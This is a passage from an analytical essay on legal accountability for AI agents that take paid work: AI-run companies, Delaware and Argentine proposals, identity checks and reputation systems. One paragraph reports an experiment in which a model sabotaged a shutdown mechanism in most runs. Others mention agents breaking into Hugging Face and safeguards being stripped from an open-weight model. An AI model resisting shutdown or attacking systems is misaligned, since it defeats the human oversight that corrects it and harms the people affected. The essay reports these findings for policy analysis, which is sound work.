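Arbel and colleagues argue that an A-corp would turn a shifting group of agents into a unit with coherent goals. Agents need resources to pursue any goal, above all the computing power they run on. If the company holds those resources, the main agent has reason to share the master key only with agents that have the same goals. An agent with different goals will spend the company's money on something else, and the company may fail. The companies that survive would tend to be those whose agents share the same goals. They would also avoid breaking the law, even if no agent cared about the law, because paying damages would use up resources they needed.

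In the first step, Arbel and colleagues mean only that an agent acts in ways that tend to bring about some result and adjusts when the consequences change, which does not require feelings. Their online simulation, in which language models respond to changing legal penalties, is some evidence for this view. But it is harder for an agent to remember a penalty halfway through a difficult repair than to respond to one in a simulation.

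The argument is weaker when it assumes that the agent depends on the company's money. The payroll agent needs computing power for ten days, and the consultant can pay for it. If the client wins damages in December, the company will have to pay them, but its original agents will no longer exist. The incentive would work better for an agent that runs a warehouse for years, since a fine this year would leave it less to spend on stock next year.

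An owner whose aims differ from the agent's might also withdraw all the money and close the company, as Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. They suggest that owners could instead reward successful agents by letting them spend some of the company's money on the agents' own goals. The consultant seems unlikely to agree to this for a payroll repair.

To share the master key safely, the main agent must judge other agents' goals, and Arbel and colleagues admit that it may not even know its own. There is little evidence on whether models regard their copies as part of themselves. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 Palisade Research experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care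 about their copies, but the more dramatic wording may have affected the models in other ways.

That leaves natural selection among companies. It would be slow if owners kept refilling the accounts of badly run companies, and it would favour profitable companies rather than lawful ones. Skipping a backup saves money unless something goes wrong and someone traces it to the company, so even a company with coherent goals can choose to skip it.

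### What Delaware's draft would require

Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, has a more cautious proposal. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, with one owner and an AI agent as manager. Applicants could form one only within a *regulatory sandbox*, a temporary programme that lets selected firms test something new under supervision while exempt from some rules.

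| Subject | Rule in the draft of 2 June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Admission | A committee with ten voting members decides, normally within 30 days. The applicant must describe the risks and show that it can shut the agent down. Each new use needs its own application. |
| Capital | The Secretary of State sets a minimum. The company must hold at least that much in cash or similar assets, and its total assets must exceed its liabilities by more than the minimum. |
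| Logging | The agent must document every action in a signed record. The owner must keep all business records of the test for at least two years after leaving the programme. |
| Disclosure | Before dealing with a client, the company must give the owner's name and contact details, its registration number, the end date of the test and notice of the limits on liability. |
| Suspension | The administrator can suspend the owner immediately and order the company dissolved. The owner can appeal to the committee but not to a court. |
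| Expiry | A test can last 24 months and the programme 30 months from its start. The Act expires 36 months after enactment unless lawmakers extend it. |

The logging rule would help the payroll client, because "records" include everything the agent receives or produces. The draft would also make intent easier to prove, because the law would presume that an agent intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences, and that the company knew whatever the agent could derive from its training. A client that alleged deception would no longer face the objection that software has no beliefs.

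But the draft does not guarantee thin identity. Only an organisation formed under Delaware law may apply, so the consultant would first have to set up an ordinary Delaware company to own the AIC. The client would then learn the company's name, but perhaps not the consultant's. The state would receive more information in the application, including the legal records of key personnel, but would keep that information confidential.

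The duty to keep records may also end too early. If a test ended 30 months after enactment, the owner would have to keep its records until month 54, but the Act would expire in month 36. The draft has no clause about what happens to the duty between those two dates.

An AIC would make little sense for a single payroll repair. Approval could take longer than the ten-day job, and the company would owe an annual tax of $1,000, half the fee. The committee might also decide that fixing software is not the "novel" use of an agent that the programme is meant to test. An operator with hundreds of similar contracts would be a more likely applicant.

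The June text has no bill number and would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass. Its sponsors wrote it for a General Assembly whose regular session ended on 30 June 2026, so they would probably have to introduce it again in 2027.

### What Argentina's bill requires of humans

On 29 May 2026, Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 companies law. Reports conflict on whether companies run by AI agents would need human owners. According to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), AI agents could own and operate a company with no shareholders. *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval, describes a narrower change, in which a company could do business through AI agents without *employees* and would have to include "Automated" in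 its name.

The narrower reading is more convincing. Current Argentine law does not recognise a company without people behind it, according to El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina*. The bill would let any type of company have a single member, but every company would still need at least one. The bill also does not make AI a legal person, so an agent could not legally own shares. However, the immediate owner need not be human. Marval notes that one single-member company could own part of another, so the consultant could own the company indirectly through a chain of others.

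The bill has more explicit requirements for human involvement in a second type of company, based on the *decentralised autonomous organisation*, or DAO, whose rules run as code on a blockchain. Its administrators must be human, and its code must ensure that only identified members can buy or transfer shares. The person who sets it up, called the promoter, is personally liable for obligations from the formation period, but only until the company is properly registered. The Next Web's description of "a human on the hook for its debts" is therefore misleading for a company already in business. The payroll client could claim against the company's assets, but could claim against an administrator only for wrongdoing, such as abusing their powers or breaking the law.

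President Javier Milei defended the plan against the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had warned that no accountable human would be left. In the Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), Milei argued that if AI companies are riskier, there is more reason to make them legal persons, because their victims need identifiable assets to claim against. This is a good answer if the alternative is an anonymous program. But a legal person can have no assets, and Milei did not mention any minimum capital.

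At a Senate committee hearing in June, the bill met objections about liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, 2026). The committee took it up again on 11 August (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026), and a week later *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (La Prensa, 2026) reported that experts were still divided over it. That month the government decided to amend the bill, mainly the part on automated companies (El Día, *Reformar las reformas*, 2026), so the final human requirements may differ from those in the May text. A separate bill, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would also allow automated companies, and its summary lists human responsibility and the identification of beneficial owners.

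### Owners who could have prevented the harm

The main objection to all these companies is *limited liability*, the rule that owners do not normally have to pay a company's debts themselves. It can make a careless choice profitable. Suppose a $500 backup would reduce the chance of a $60,000 loss by two percentage points. The backup would save $1,200 on average, so anyone who faced the whole loss should buy it. A company with only $22,000 to lose would save $440 on average, so it would do better to skip the backup. In general, if a precaution costs *c* and reduces the chance of a large loss by *p*, a company that cares only about money will take it only if it has more than *c*/*p* to lose. In this example, that threshold is $25,000.

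Arbel and colleagues still favour limited liability, partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps. They point out that courts can already hold owners personally liable if they underfund a company, mix its money with their own, use it for fraud or order the wrongful act. They also argue that the threat of a penalty would not change the behaviour of an owner who could not have prevented the harm. They would accept stricter rules, even unlimited liability, if experience showed they were needed.

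Their reply is reasonable in principle, but it leaves the client to prove that the owner was at fault. There may be a message if the consultant ordered the agent to skip the backup, but if the consultant let the agent decide, there may be no evidence of a human decision.

Under Delaware's draft, owners can lose their protection from liability if the company lacked adequate capital when the harm occurred. They are also liable if they used the company for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or let it do business that they should have known was outside its stated purpose. These conditions would cover an owner who left the company without money, but not one who kept the minimum capital in it and neglected everything else.

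### One company for every contract

An operator can also form many companies at little cost. One with $50,000 could put it all in one company or split it among a hundred companies with $500 each. A client with a $60,000 loss could recover $50,000 from the single company, but only $500 from one of the hundred. Suspending one company would also achieve little if the operator had ninety-nine others.

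Legal scholars anticipated some of this before agents could do paid work. In 2015, Shawn Bayern argued that American business law already let software run a company, because decisions could follow a set procedure instead of a person's judgment. In 2018, Lynn LoPucki called for a ban on companies controlled by algorithms, which LoPucki thought would be useful mostly for crime. Arbel and colleagues recount LoPucki's concern that anyone can easily form a company and that such companies might move to wherever the rules were weakest. Researchers easily found firms willing to sell anonymous shell companies, which supports LoPucki's concern.

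Arbel and colleagues reply that registration fees and capital would discourage anyone from forming many companies, and that AT&T has not split itself into millions of subsidiaries. But a large telephone company is a poor guide to what a small operator would do. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case that they cite on underfunded companies, a taxi owner had split a fleet among ten companies with two cabs each. The state's highest court would not hold the owner personally liable on that ground alone. An AI agent could also handle the paperwork that makes running dozens of companies a nuisance for a human.

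Delaware's draft deals with this better because it requires approval for each new use and separate cash for each company. A hundred AICs would owe $100,000 a year in tax alone. The draft also blocks the extreme case of software controlling a company with no owner left, since an AIC without an owner must dissolve. But the operator could still form cheaper companies elsewhere. Arbel and colleagues suggest that large countries could require foreign companies to meet their standards in exchange for access to their markets and computing power.

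### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also deny personhood to animals and parts of the environment. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has similarly written that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop, according to The Next Web.

These laws probably would not prevent a human-owned company from using an agent as its manager, because the company would be the legal person. They would conflict with any plan to let the agent own property or sign contracts in its own name. Delaware's draft comes close to what they forbid, because it defines "person" to include an AI agent where the word refers to a company's manager. If Utah copied the draft, its lawmakers would have to reword that definition or make an exception to their own ban.

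Arbel and colleagues want the A-corp to have legal personality because it is useful, as it is for ordinary companies. They do not base their proposal on rights or consciousness.

### What the payroll client could recover

Suppose again that the testing sub-agent overwrites the pay records, a $60,000 loss. The consultant has $100,000 in personal savings. If there is a company, it holds a required minimum of $20,000 plus the $2,000 fee. (The minimum and the savings are invented, and the table ignores legal costs and other creditors.)

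| Situation | From the company | From the consultant |
|---|---|---|
| The consultant personally promised to keep the records intact | No company | $60,000 |
| The consultant signed under a false name and cannot be found | No company | $0 |
| The company signed, and the consultant was not at fault | $22,000 | $0 |
| The company signed, and the client proves that the consultant was careless | $22,000 | $38,000 |

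The company helps the client only if the consultant would otherwise be out of reach or unable to pay. But a consultant who plans to disappear will not voluntarily leave $20,000 in a company account. If the consultant is honest and solvent, the client loses $38,000 by accepting the company's signature instead of the consultant's, unless the client can prove carelessness.

The client might recover more under one reading of Delaware's draft. The owner of an AIC must add money whenever the company needs it to remain adequately capitalised, and a creditor may enforce that duty. After a $60,000 judgment, the company would need more than $80,000 in assets, so the owner would have to add over $58,000 to the existing $22,000. The total would cover the client's whole loss. But another section protects owners from liability for the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", so a court would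 have to decide which rule prevails. Even if the client won, the Delaware company that owns the AIC would owe the money, and the consultant could have taken all the money out of that company since its admission to the programme.

Collecting even the $22,000 could be difficult. The draft does not require a separate deposit, so the agent would run the business from the same account that holds the cash. The Canadian client would also have to sue in Delaware's Court of Chancery, the only court allowed to hear disputes over these transactions. Before handing over the login, the client could more simply ask the consultant to guarantee the company's promises personally, as banks often ask of people who borrow through small companies.

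## Who should have to check an agent's identity?

Freelance platforms are best placed to check who is behind an agent, because one check can serve many contracts and the platform can withhold the fee. Clients control the login, so they are best placed to check what the agent may do. Few laws require either check. As of December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to require AI agents in general to carry an ID that can be traced to a principal. Existing identity rules for online marketplaces mainly protect consumers.

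### What marketplaces must already check

Article 30 of the EU's Digital Services Act, in force since February 2024, requires online marketplaces to identify their *traders*, the people or companies that sell there in the course of business. Before a trader can offer anything to consumers in the EU, the marketplace must collect contact details, a copy of an identity document or an electronic ID, and payment account details. It must make its best efforts to check these details against official databases or supporting documents, and it must suspend traders who do not correct false information. Consumers can see the trader's name and contact details but not the identity document.

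The article covers services as well as goods, so it can apply to a freelance platform. If a family in Lyon hired the consultant to build a wedding website, the platform would have to identify the consultant and show the family the consultant's name. But the payroll client is a company, so it is not a consumer under the Act, which defines a consumer as someone acting outside their trade or profession. The client is also in Canada. A platform that admits only business clients has no duty under article 30, and the Act exempts most small platforms.

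The American equivalent, the INFORM Consumers Act, has applied since June 2023 to sellers with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue within a year. Marketplaces must collect and verify these sellers' bank account, tax number and contact details, and sellers with $20,000 or more in annual revenue must generally disclose their name and address to buyers. The Act covers only new or unused physical consumer products, so it doesn't apply to freelance services such as software repair.

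A tax rule comes closer to covering the payroll job. Since 2023, an EU directive known as DAC7 has required platforms to collect the names, addresses and taxpayer numbers of people who sell personal services through them, including online work, and to report their income. It covers sellers like the consultant in Portugal, but the information goes to tax authorities, not clients. The directive also defines a personal service as work that *individuals* perform. A consultant whose agent did everything might argue that no individual repaired the payroll software, though a tax authority could reply that the agent was only a tool.

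None of these laws requires a platform to ask whether a seller uses an agent.

### Payment firms

The firm that sends the $2,000 to Portugal must already know whose account receives it and can hold the money if something looks wrong, but it cannot see who repaired the software.

In 2025, Visa, Mastercard and Google announced schemes for the opposite situation, in which an agent spends its principal's money. Suppose the payroll agent tries to buy $50 of server time for its tests.

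- **Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol** helps the shop distinguish an approved agent from a hostile bot. The agent signs its request to the shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against a public key in a directory. The signing method is the one behind Web Bot Auth, the proposed standard for recognising automated visitors.
- **Mastercard's Agent Pay** registers the agent and gives it a token, a substitute for the card number that works only for that agent and within limits the cardholder has set. A thief who copied the token could not use it freely elsewhere.
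- **Google's Agent Payments Protocol** records what the customer agreed to. A customer who is present signs the exact basket and price. One who is absent signs an instruction in advance, such as "server time, at most $50, this week", and the agent buys within it.

All three verify an agent's enrolment or a customer's consent, but they rely largely on the bank that issued the card for the customer's legal identity.

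The designs published in 2025 also left disputed payments mostly to the card networks' ordinary rules. If a thief uses a card online, the shop usually bears the loss, but the cardholder's bank generally bears it if the bank authenticated the purchase. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit-card use to $50. It is less clear what happens when a properly authorised agent buys the wrong thing. If the agent bought server time in the wrong country, for example, the shop delivered what the agent ordered and nobody stole the card. Google's signed instructions would help show whether the customer or the agent made the mistake, but they do not determine who pays.

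These schemes suit shopping because a purchase has a fixed price and a refund can usually undo it. In the payroll contract, the agent receives the main payment, so a card network has no purchase by the agent to approve. The work also lasts ten days, and the parties may disagree about its quality months later. Even a full refund would return only $2,000 to a client that had lost $60,000 worth of pay records. The schemes also do nothing when the agent logs in to the payroll system, which is the most dangerous point in the contract.

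A payment firm can block an agent only if the agent needs the kind of payment the firm handles. Hadfield and colleagues warn that tight limits on agents could push them towards cryptocurrencies, which often have no identity check and no way to reverse a transaction. In the United States, FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), proposed jointly with the banking regulators, would require issuers of *stablecoins*, digital coins tied to a currency such as the dollar, to identify their customers. But coins can pass between private wallets without the issuer's involvement, so an issuer may know who bought a coin from it and who finally redeemed it, and nothing about the contractors who were paid with it in between.

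### The cloud rule that never took effect

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed know-your-customer (KYC) requirements for companies that rent out computing power. Its *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would have required American providers to verify every foreign customer's identity before opening an account, along with the identity of anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer or had substantial control over it. Providers would also have had to collect payment details and the IP addresses customers logged in from, and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to do the same.

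If the rule had taken effect, it might have covered the payroll job. The agent runs on servers in Ireland, but the proposal covered any service an American company owned, wherever the servers were. The provider would then have identified the operator in Singapore, because the operator rents the servers. It would probably not have identified the consultant, who buys a hosted agent from the operator without opening a cloud account. The records were also meant for law enforcement, so the client could not simply have asked for them.

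The internet infrastructure trade group i2Coalition (2024) objected that providers would have to collect information from all their customers, Americans included, to tell which ones were foreign. The proposal did require procedures to establish whether each customer and each beneficial owner was American. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the aim of keeping foreign hackers off American servers but predicted that the measures would be ineffective.

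Commerce never finalised the rule. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind it, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. A bill that Josh Gottheimer introduced in the House of Representatives (2026) would order the department to write such rules within 180 days, but it covers foreign entities that train AI models or carry out cyberattacks, not agents that take freelance work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the 2023 order a "functional precedent" for KYC in cloud computing. That is too generous, because the order only told Commerce to propose rules, and providers never had to follow them. The paper argues more convincingly that such rules are weak because a customer refused by one provider can split the work among several others or go abroad.

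Since then, American policy has concentrated on Chinese companies' access to large numbers of chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule in force since 19 November. Suppliers need a licence for advanced chips that they know will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres will therefore have to check who owns their biggest customers. The threshold for "significant" equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far more than a freelancer's agent would use.

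The Remote Access Security Act would widen the Commerce Department's powers by letting it regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled technology. The department would decide what to restrict. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). It was still waiting for a Senate vote in late July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

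A simple calculation shows why rules about large-scale computing would miss the payroll agent. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes audits that would add up each customer's use with the formula

*operations* = *peak operations per second* × *utilisation* × *active seconds* × *number of chips*.

Suppose the agent had one H100 to itself for all ten days and used 40% of its capacity. The chip can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, so the total would be

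10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 864,000 × 1 ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>20</sup>.

The 2023 order required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, almost 300,000 times as many. Under the proposed audits, providers would also report only twice a year, and by then the agent would probably have finished the job and disappeared. A cloud provider could still help an investigator who had the agent's internet address and wanted to know who had rented the server.

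### The developer's view

A developer that hosts its own model can see the requests an agent sends to it, and can stop the agent almost immediately by closing the operator's account. Such access controls already work at scale. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from an AI policy think tank, says the US Commerce Secretary told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to export two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. Anthropic then shut down access to them. A government could use the same route to require developers to identify their customers.

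Developers have serious weaknesses as gatekeepers. The developer's customer in the payroll job is the operator, so an identity check would again identify the operator and not the consultant. To notice that the agent was doing something wrong, the developer would also have to read the client's code and perhaps its employees' salaries, which the client may never have agreed to. And a principal can avoid the developer altogether by using an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run.

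Hadfield and colleagues suggest that developers train their agents to make checks easier, for example by refusing cryptocurrency payments unless a human has explicitly authorised them. Developers could also train agents to declare that they are software. Arbel and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because some developers will not cooperate and users can undo the training. They point to a version of OpenAI's open-weight model from which volunteers had removed most of the safeguards.

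### Comparing the five

| Gatekeeper | What it can see | What it can block | Main cost of checking | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance platform | The account holder's documents, messages and contracts on its site | The account, new proposals and the payout | Reviews that cost more than it earns on small contracts | Sharing a password, or dealing with the client directly |
| Payment firm | Who receives the money and where it goes next | Payouts, and purchases by the agent | Honest payments that it delays by mistake | A straw principal's account, or cryptocurrency |
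| Client | What the login does inside its own systems | The login | Staff time and expertise that a small company may lack | Finding a less careful client |
| Cloud provider | Who rents the servers and how much they use | The servers | Collecting documents from huge numbers of ordinary customers | Another provider or private hardware |
| Developer | The operator's account, and the agent's requests if it hosts the model | Access to the model | Reading customers' private work | An open-weight model |

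Only the platform and the payment firm deal directly with the consultant in this job. The platform has the advantage of also knowing about the contract and being able to compare contractors. Having a platform do the checking is also cheaper. If a review costs $150 and a contractor has 20 clients a year, separate reviews by every client would cost $3,000.

A platform's identity check can't replace the client's own, because the platform doesn't know when a testing sub-agent asks for the client's live database and couldn't block the request if it did. Cloud providers and developers are more useful as a backup, for stopping an agent that attacks people who never hired it. OpenAI, for example, could shut down the agents that broke into Hugging Face once somebody had traced them.

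### Would businesses check without a law?

Hadfield and colleagues think checks on agents could begin voluntarily, without a new law. They regard know-your-customer (KYC) checks across the whole economy as "onerous and hard to implement effectively or uniformly." Arbel and colleagues also expect some voluntary demand, because clients will want to know they can recover their losses. But they argue that the law must eventually require agents that act publicly to present credentials from a registered company, and require businesses to demand them.

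The two positions overlap. Hadfield and colleagues also want agents to show more information before they open bank accounts or rent AI chips, which would probably require a legal duty to work everywhere. Arbel and colleagues would accept a lighter law that covered only high-risk fields such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure. They disagree mainly about what would happen if businesses were not required to check, which depends on who loses money when an unchecked agent does harm.

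Suppose an unchecked agent has a 1% chance of causing the $60,000 loss in the payroll job, and a $150 review would halve that chance. (The probabilities are invented.) The review then prevents an average of $300 in losses, so somebody should pay for it. Whether anybody does depends on how the loss falls:

| Party | Its loss if the harm occurs | Average saving from the review | Worth $150 to it? |
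|---|---|---|---|
| Platform that refunds its 10% commission | $200 | $1 | No |
| Client that bears the whole loss | $60,000 | $300 | Yes |
| Client that bears one-third of the loss | $20,000 | $100 | No |
| Employees who bear the other two-thirds | $40,000 | $200 | Yes, but they have no say |

If the client bears the whole loss, Hadfield and colleagues are probably right. The client will review the contractor or pay the platform extra to do it, and a law would add little. The payment schemes fit this pattern. Banks and shops pay for fraudulent card purchases, so they had reason to want checks on agents before any government required them.

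The case for a legal duty is stronger if the sub-agent leaks the employees' bank details. Much of the harm then falls on the 300 employees, who did not choose the consultant and may not know that the contract exists. Voluntary checking cannot protect strangers like them, or like a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car. This is the first of four gaps that Arbel and colleagues identify in voluntary checking. The second is that agents can present false credentials. The third is that both sides of a deal may want secrecy, as a money launderer and a willing platform do. The fourth is that a business that would rather not know can avoid both the expense of checking and the blame for what it might have found.

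The last gap is the most worrying for freelance platforms. In the example, a platform would find the review worthwhile only if it stood to lose at least $30,000, or 150 times its commission. Damage to its reputation might account for some of that loss, but a client that loses its pay records may blame the consultant and never learn that the platform skipped a check. Banks took identity checks seriously only under the threat of large penalties, and some still neglected them.

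Arbel and colleagues would make businesses that fail to verify an agent jointly liable for the harm it causes. They would also bar unregistered agents from the legitimate financial system and punish anyone who presented false credentials. Joint liability would change the third row of the table, because a client that might have to compensate its employees in full would again gain $300 from the review. This would seem harsh on a small company that had been deceived, but it would give the employees someone to sue if the principal had vanished.

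They say their plan would put no new identification burden on humans who act for themselves. A client would therefore have to demand credentials from an agent but not from a person, and an undeclared agent would claim to be a person. A duty that depends on access would avoid this problem. Anyone who wanted a login to 300 people's salary and bank details would have to prove who was answerable for the work, whether a human or an agent did it. This would burden some honest human freelancers, but many already pass identity checks to join a platform. It would also protect a bakery's payroll records, which a law limited to finance and health care might not cover.

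### What the law requires of agents in December 2026

Most of the rules that mention agents or bots concern whether people know they are dealing with software. One is the disclosure duty in the EU's AI Act, which took effect in August. A provider that breaches it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The provider does not have to reveal the principal. The duty also protects only humans, so the payroll agent can open files through the client's software without disclosing that it is an AI.

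Since July 2019, a narrower California law has forbidden anyone to use a bot to mislead a person in the state about the bot's artificial identity in order to encourage a sale of goods or services. If the payroll client's manager were in California, an agent that won the contract by posing as a human could break this law. The agent could comply by clearly disclosing that it was a bot, even if the consultant stayed anonymous.

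Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to give each agent its own identity, link that identity to a responsible human, department or supervising agent, and limit what the agent can access. This is good advice for the operator in Singapore, but the framework is voluntary.

| Place | Measure | Binding? | Must the client learn who the principal is? |
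|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act disclosure duty | Yes | No, only that it is dealing with AI |
| EU | Digital Services Act, article 30 | Yes, for marketplaces that serve consumers | Only if the client is a consumer and the principal is the trader |
| California | Ban on deceptive bots in sales | Yes | No |
| Singapore | Framework for agentic AI | No | No |
| China | Agent standards and registration system | No | No |
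| United States, federal | Executive order of 2 June 2026 | On federal agencies | No |

The American order takes a different approach by punishing misuse afterwards. According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), the order tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, or who use agents to obtain data unlawfully for a crime. It also sets up a voluntary framework for developers to engage with the government before they release their most advanced models. If the consultant's agent stole the employees' bank details, prosecutors could have a strong case, but they would first have to find the consultant.

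## What protects a client when identity cannot be checked?

The payroll client can prevent many losses without knowing who the consultant is, mainly by holding back the fee and limiting what any contractor can do in its systems. A deposit can deter small frauds, but one large enough to deter the theft of payroll data would cost far more than the job is worth. Ratings on the largest open registry for agents are cheap to fake, and insurers are still deciding which losses they will cover.

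### How large a deposit would have to be

A *bond* is money that a contractor forfeits for cheating. Whoever holds it can keep it without knowing the contractor's name. Suppose that cheating brings a gain *g* and that the client detects it with probability *p*. A contractor caught cheating loses the bond *B* and future business worth *V*. Cheating does not pay if *g* ≤ *p*(*B* + *V*), so the bond must be at least

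*B* = *g*/*p* − *V*.

Here are two frauds that the $2,000 contract makes possible, with invented figures:

| Fraud | Gain | Chance of detection | Future business lost | Bond needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the fee and delivering nothing | $2,000 | 0.8 | $500 | $2,000 |
| Stealing and selling the payroll data | $20,000 | 0.25 | $1,000 | $79,000 |

The formula assumes that a cheat keeps the gain even after the client finds out. Escrow changes this for the first fraud, because a client that notices in time does not release the fee. The cheat then collects the $2,000 only one time in five, an average of $400 per attempt. The average loss of future business is also $400, so escrow is just enough to deter this fraud without a bond.

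Escrow doesn't protect the client against the second fraud, because the thief sells the data elsewhere. A bond of $79,000 is almost 40 times the fee. If the consultant's cost of capital is 8% a year, posting the bond for the ten days of the job costs about $173. But the theft may not be discovered for months, and posting the bond for a year would cost $6,320, more than three times the fee. A surety company could guarantee the bond for a smaller premium, but sureties normally recover what they pay out from the contractor, so the company would want to check the consultant's identity itself.

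Limiting what a contractor could gain from theft is often cheaper for the client than raising the bond. If the client shares only data that a thief could sell for $500, the required bond falls from $79,000 to $1,000.

Bonds do not deter accidents. A testing sub-agent that overwrites the pay records gains nothing from doing so, and the bond can only help pay for the $60,000 loss. A bond also requires someone to decide whether the contractor cheated, and a client that could collect $79,000 by alleging a leak would have a reason to lie.

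### Why a new name has to cost something

The threat of losing future business deters cheating only if a contractor cannot start again under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, use a repeated game to model what happens when new names are free. Players meet at random, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get one point each, and two cheats get nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets two points, and the victim loses one. Everyone can see the history attached to a name.

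When names are permanent, players can keep one another honest by punishing known cheats in the next round. But if players can change names freely, one can cheat for an extra point and return as a trusted newcomer. One remedy is to make newcomers "pay their dues" by letting established players exploit them at first. A newcomer who meets an established player then loses a point instead of gaining one. A cheat who starts over therefore gives up two points to gain one, so most players will keep their names.

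Treating newcomers worse until they have earned trust is unfair to the honest ones. In theory, players could avoid this by agreeing that everyone will stop cooperating if anyone ever cheats, but then one malicious player or one accident would end cooperation for good. Friedman and Resnick prove that once even rare mistakes are possible, no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation than one that treats newcomers this way.

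They also consider two ways to make new names scarce. One is an entry fee, which lets players trust newcomers immediately but excludes people who expect to earn little. The other is a free pseudonym that each person can obtain only once in a given market. It hides the person's name but ties them to their record, much as a personhood credential does.

The problem is worse with agents because an operator can create a hundred of them in an afternoon. If a platform trusts every new agent, an operator who cheats can switch to a new one and lose no future business, so the bonds in the two examples rise to $2,500 and $80,000. Low-paid starter jobs deter a human from changing names because they take weeks of work. But an operator can put all hundred agents through starter jobs at once, or have them hire one another.

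A fee of $50 per agent would cost an operator with 100 agents $5,000, but an honest consultant would also have to pay it for a sub-agent that exists for an hour. Attaching the fee and the rating to the principal makes more sense. The platform would then need someone to confirm that the principal had not already registered under another pseudonym, even if the client never learned the principal's name.

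### Ratings on an open registry

ERC-8004 is an attempt to let agents assess strangers without a central gatekeeper. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed it as a standard for Ethereum and similar *blockchains*, shared ledgers that many computers maintain together. It went live in January 2026. The design has three registries:

- **Identity** gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes what it does and how to reach it.
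- **Reputation** records ratings from clients.
- **Validation** records independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who repeats the job and loses money for a false report.

ERC-8004 aims to match the level of protection to the value at risk, for tasks ranging from ordering a pizza to making a medical diagnosis. The payroll client would probably want validation, but *AI Agents in the Ethereum Ecosystem (ERC-8004)* (Lehmann, 2026) describes the validation registry as "in development". The standard does not require a verified person behind an agent, which Concordium criticizes in *The ERC-8004 Accountability Gap*. Concordium is building a rival registry that would link agents to verified people.

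The number of registrations is a poor guide to how many agents are working. Lehmann counts 1,172,447 registrations, but only 87,754, about 7%, have a valid link that opens. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a forum study by OB-David, found that about 95% of registered agents on Ethereum's main network had no client on record by 9 June. Some of these agents may have had clients who left no trace on the blockchain.

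The most thorough evidence comes from Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, who collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
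| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts got their first money from the same source. A shared source does not prove fraud, since strangers may have bought their first coins from the same seller. But the largest groups also moved through long lists of agents, giving the same scores with the same labels, which looks automated.

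The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can open another account and rate from there. It also accepts almost any number as a score. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a single rating of

(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

moves the average to any target *t*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought it down to zero. The standard itself warns against averaging everyone's ratings and expects outside services to select credible reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not yet exist.

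They recommend tying each rating to a payment, using medians, and limiting the influence of each principal instead of each account. The last requires a way to tell which accounts belong to the same principal. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes a method that relies on existing relationships. Honest participants extend limited trust to agents they deal with, and a group of fake agents cannot increase its total trust by vouching for one another. An honest newcomer without such relationships would presumably get little trust too, in line with Friedman and Resnick's result.

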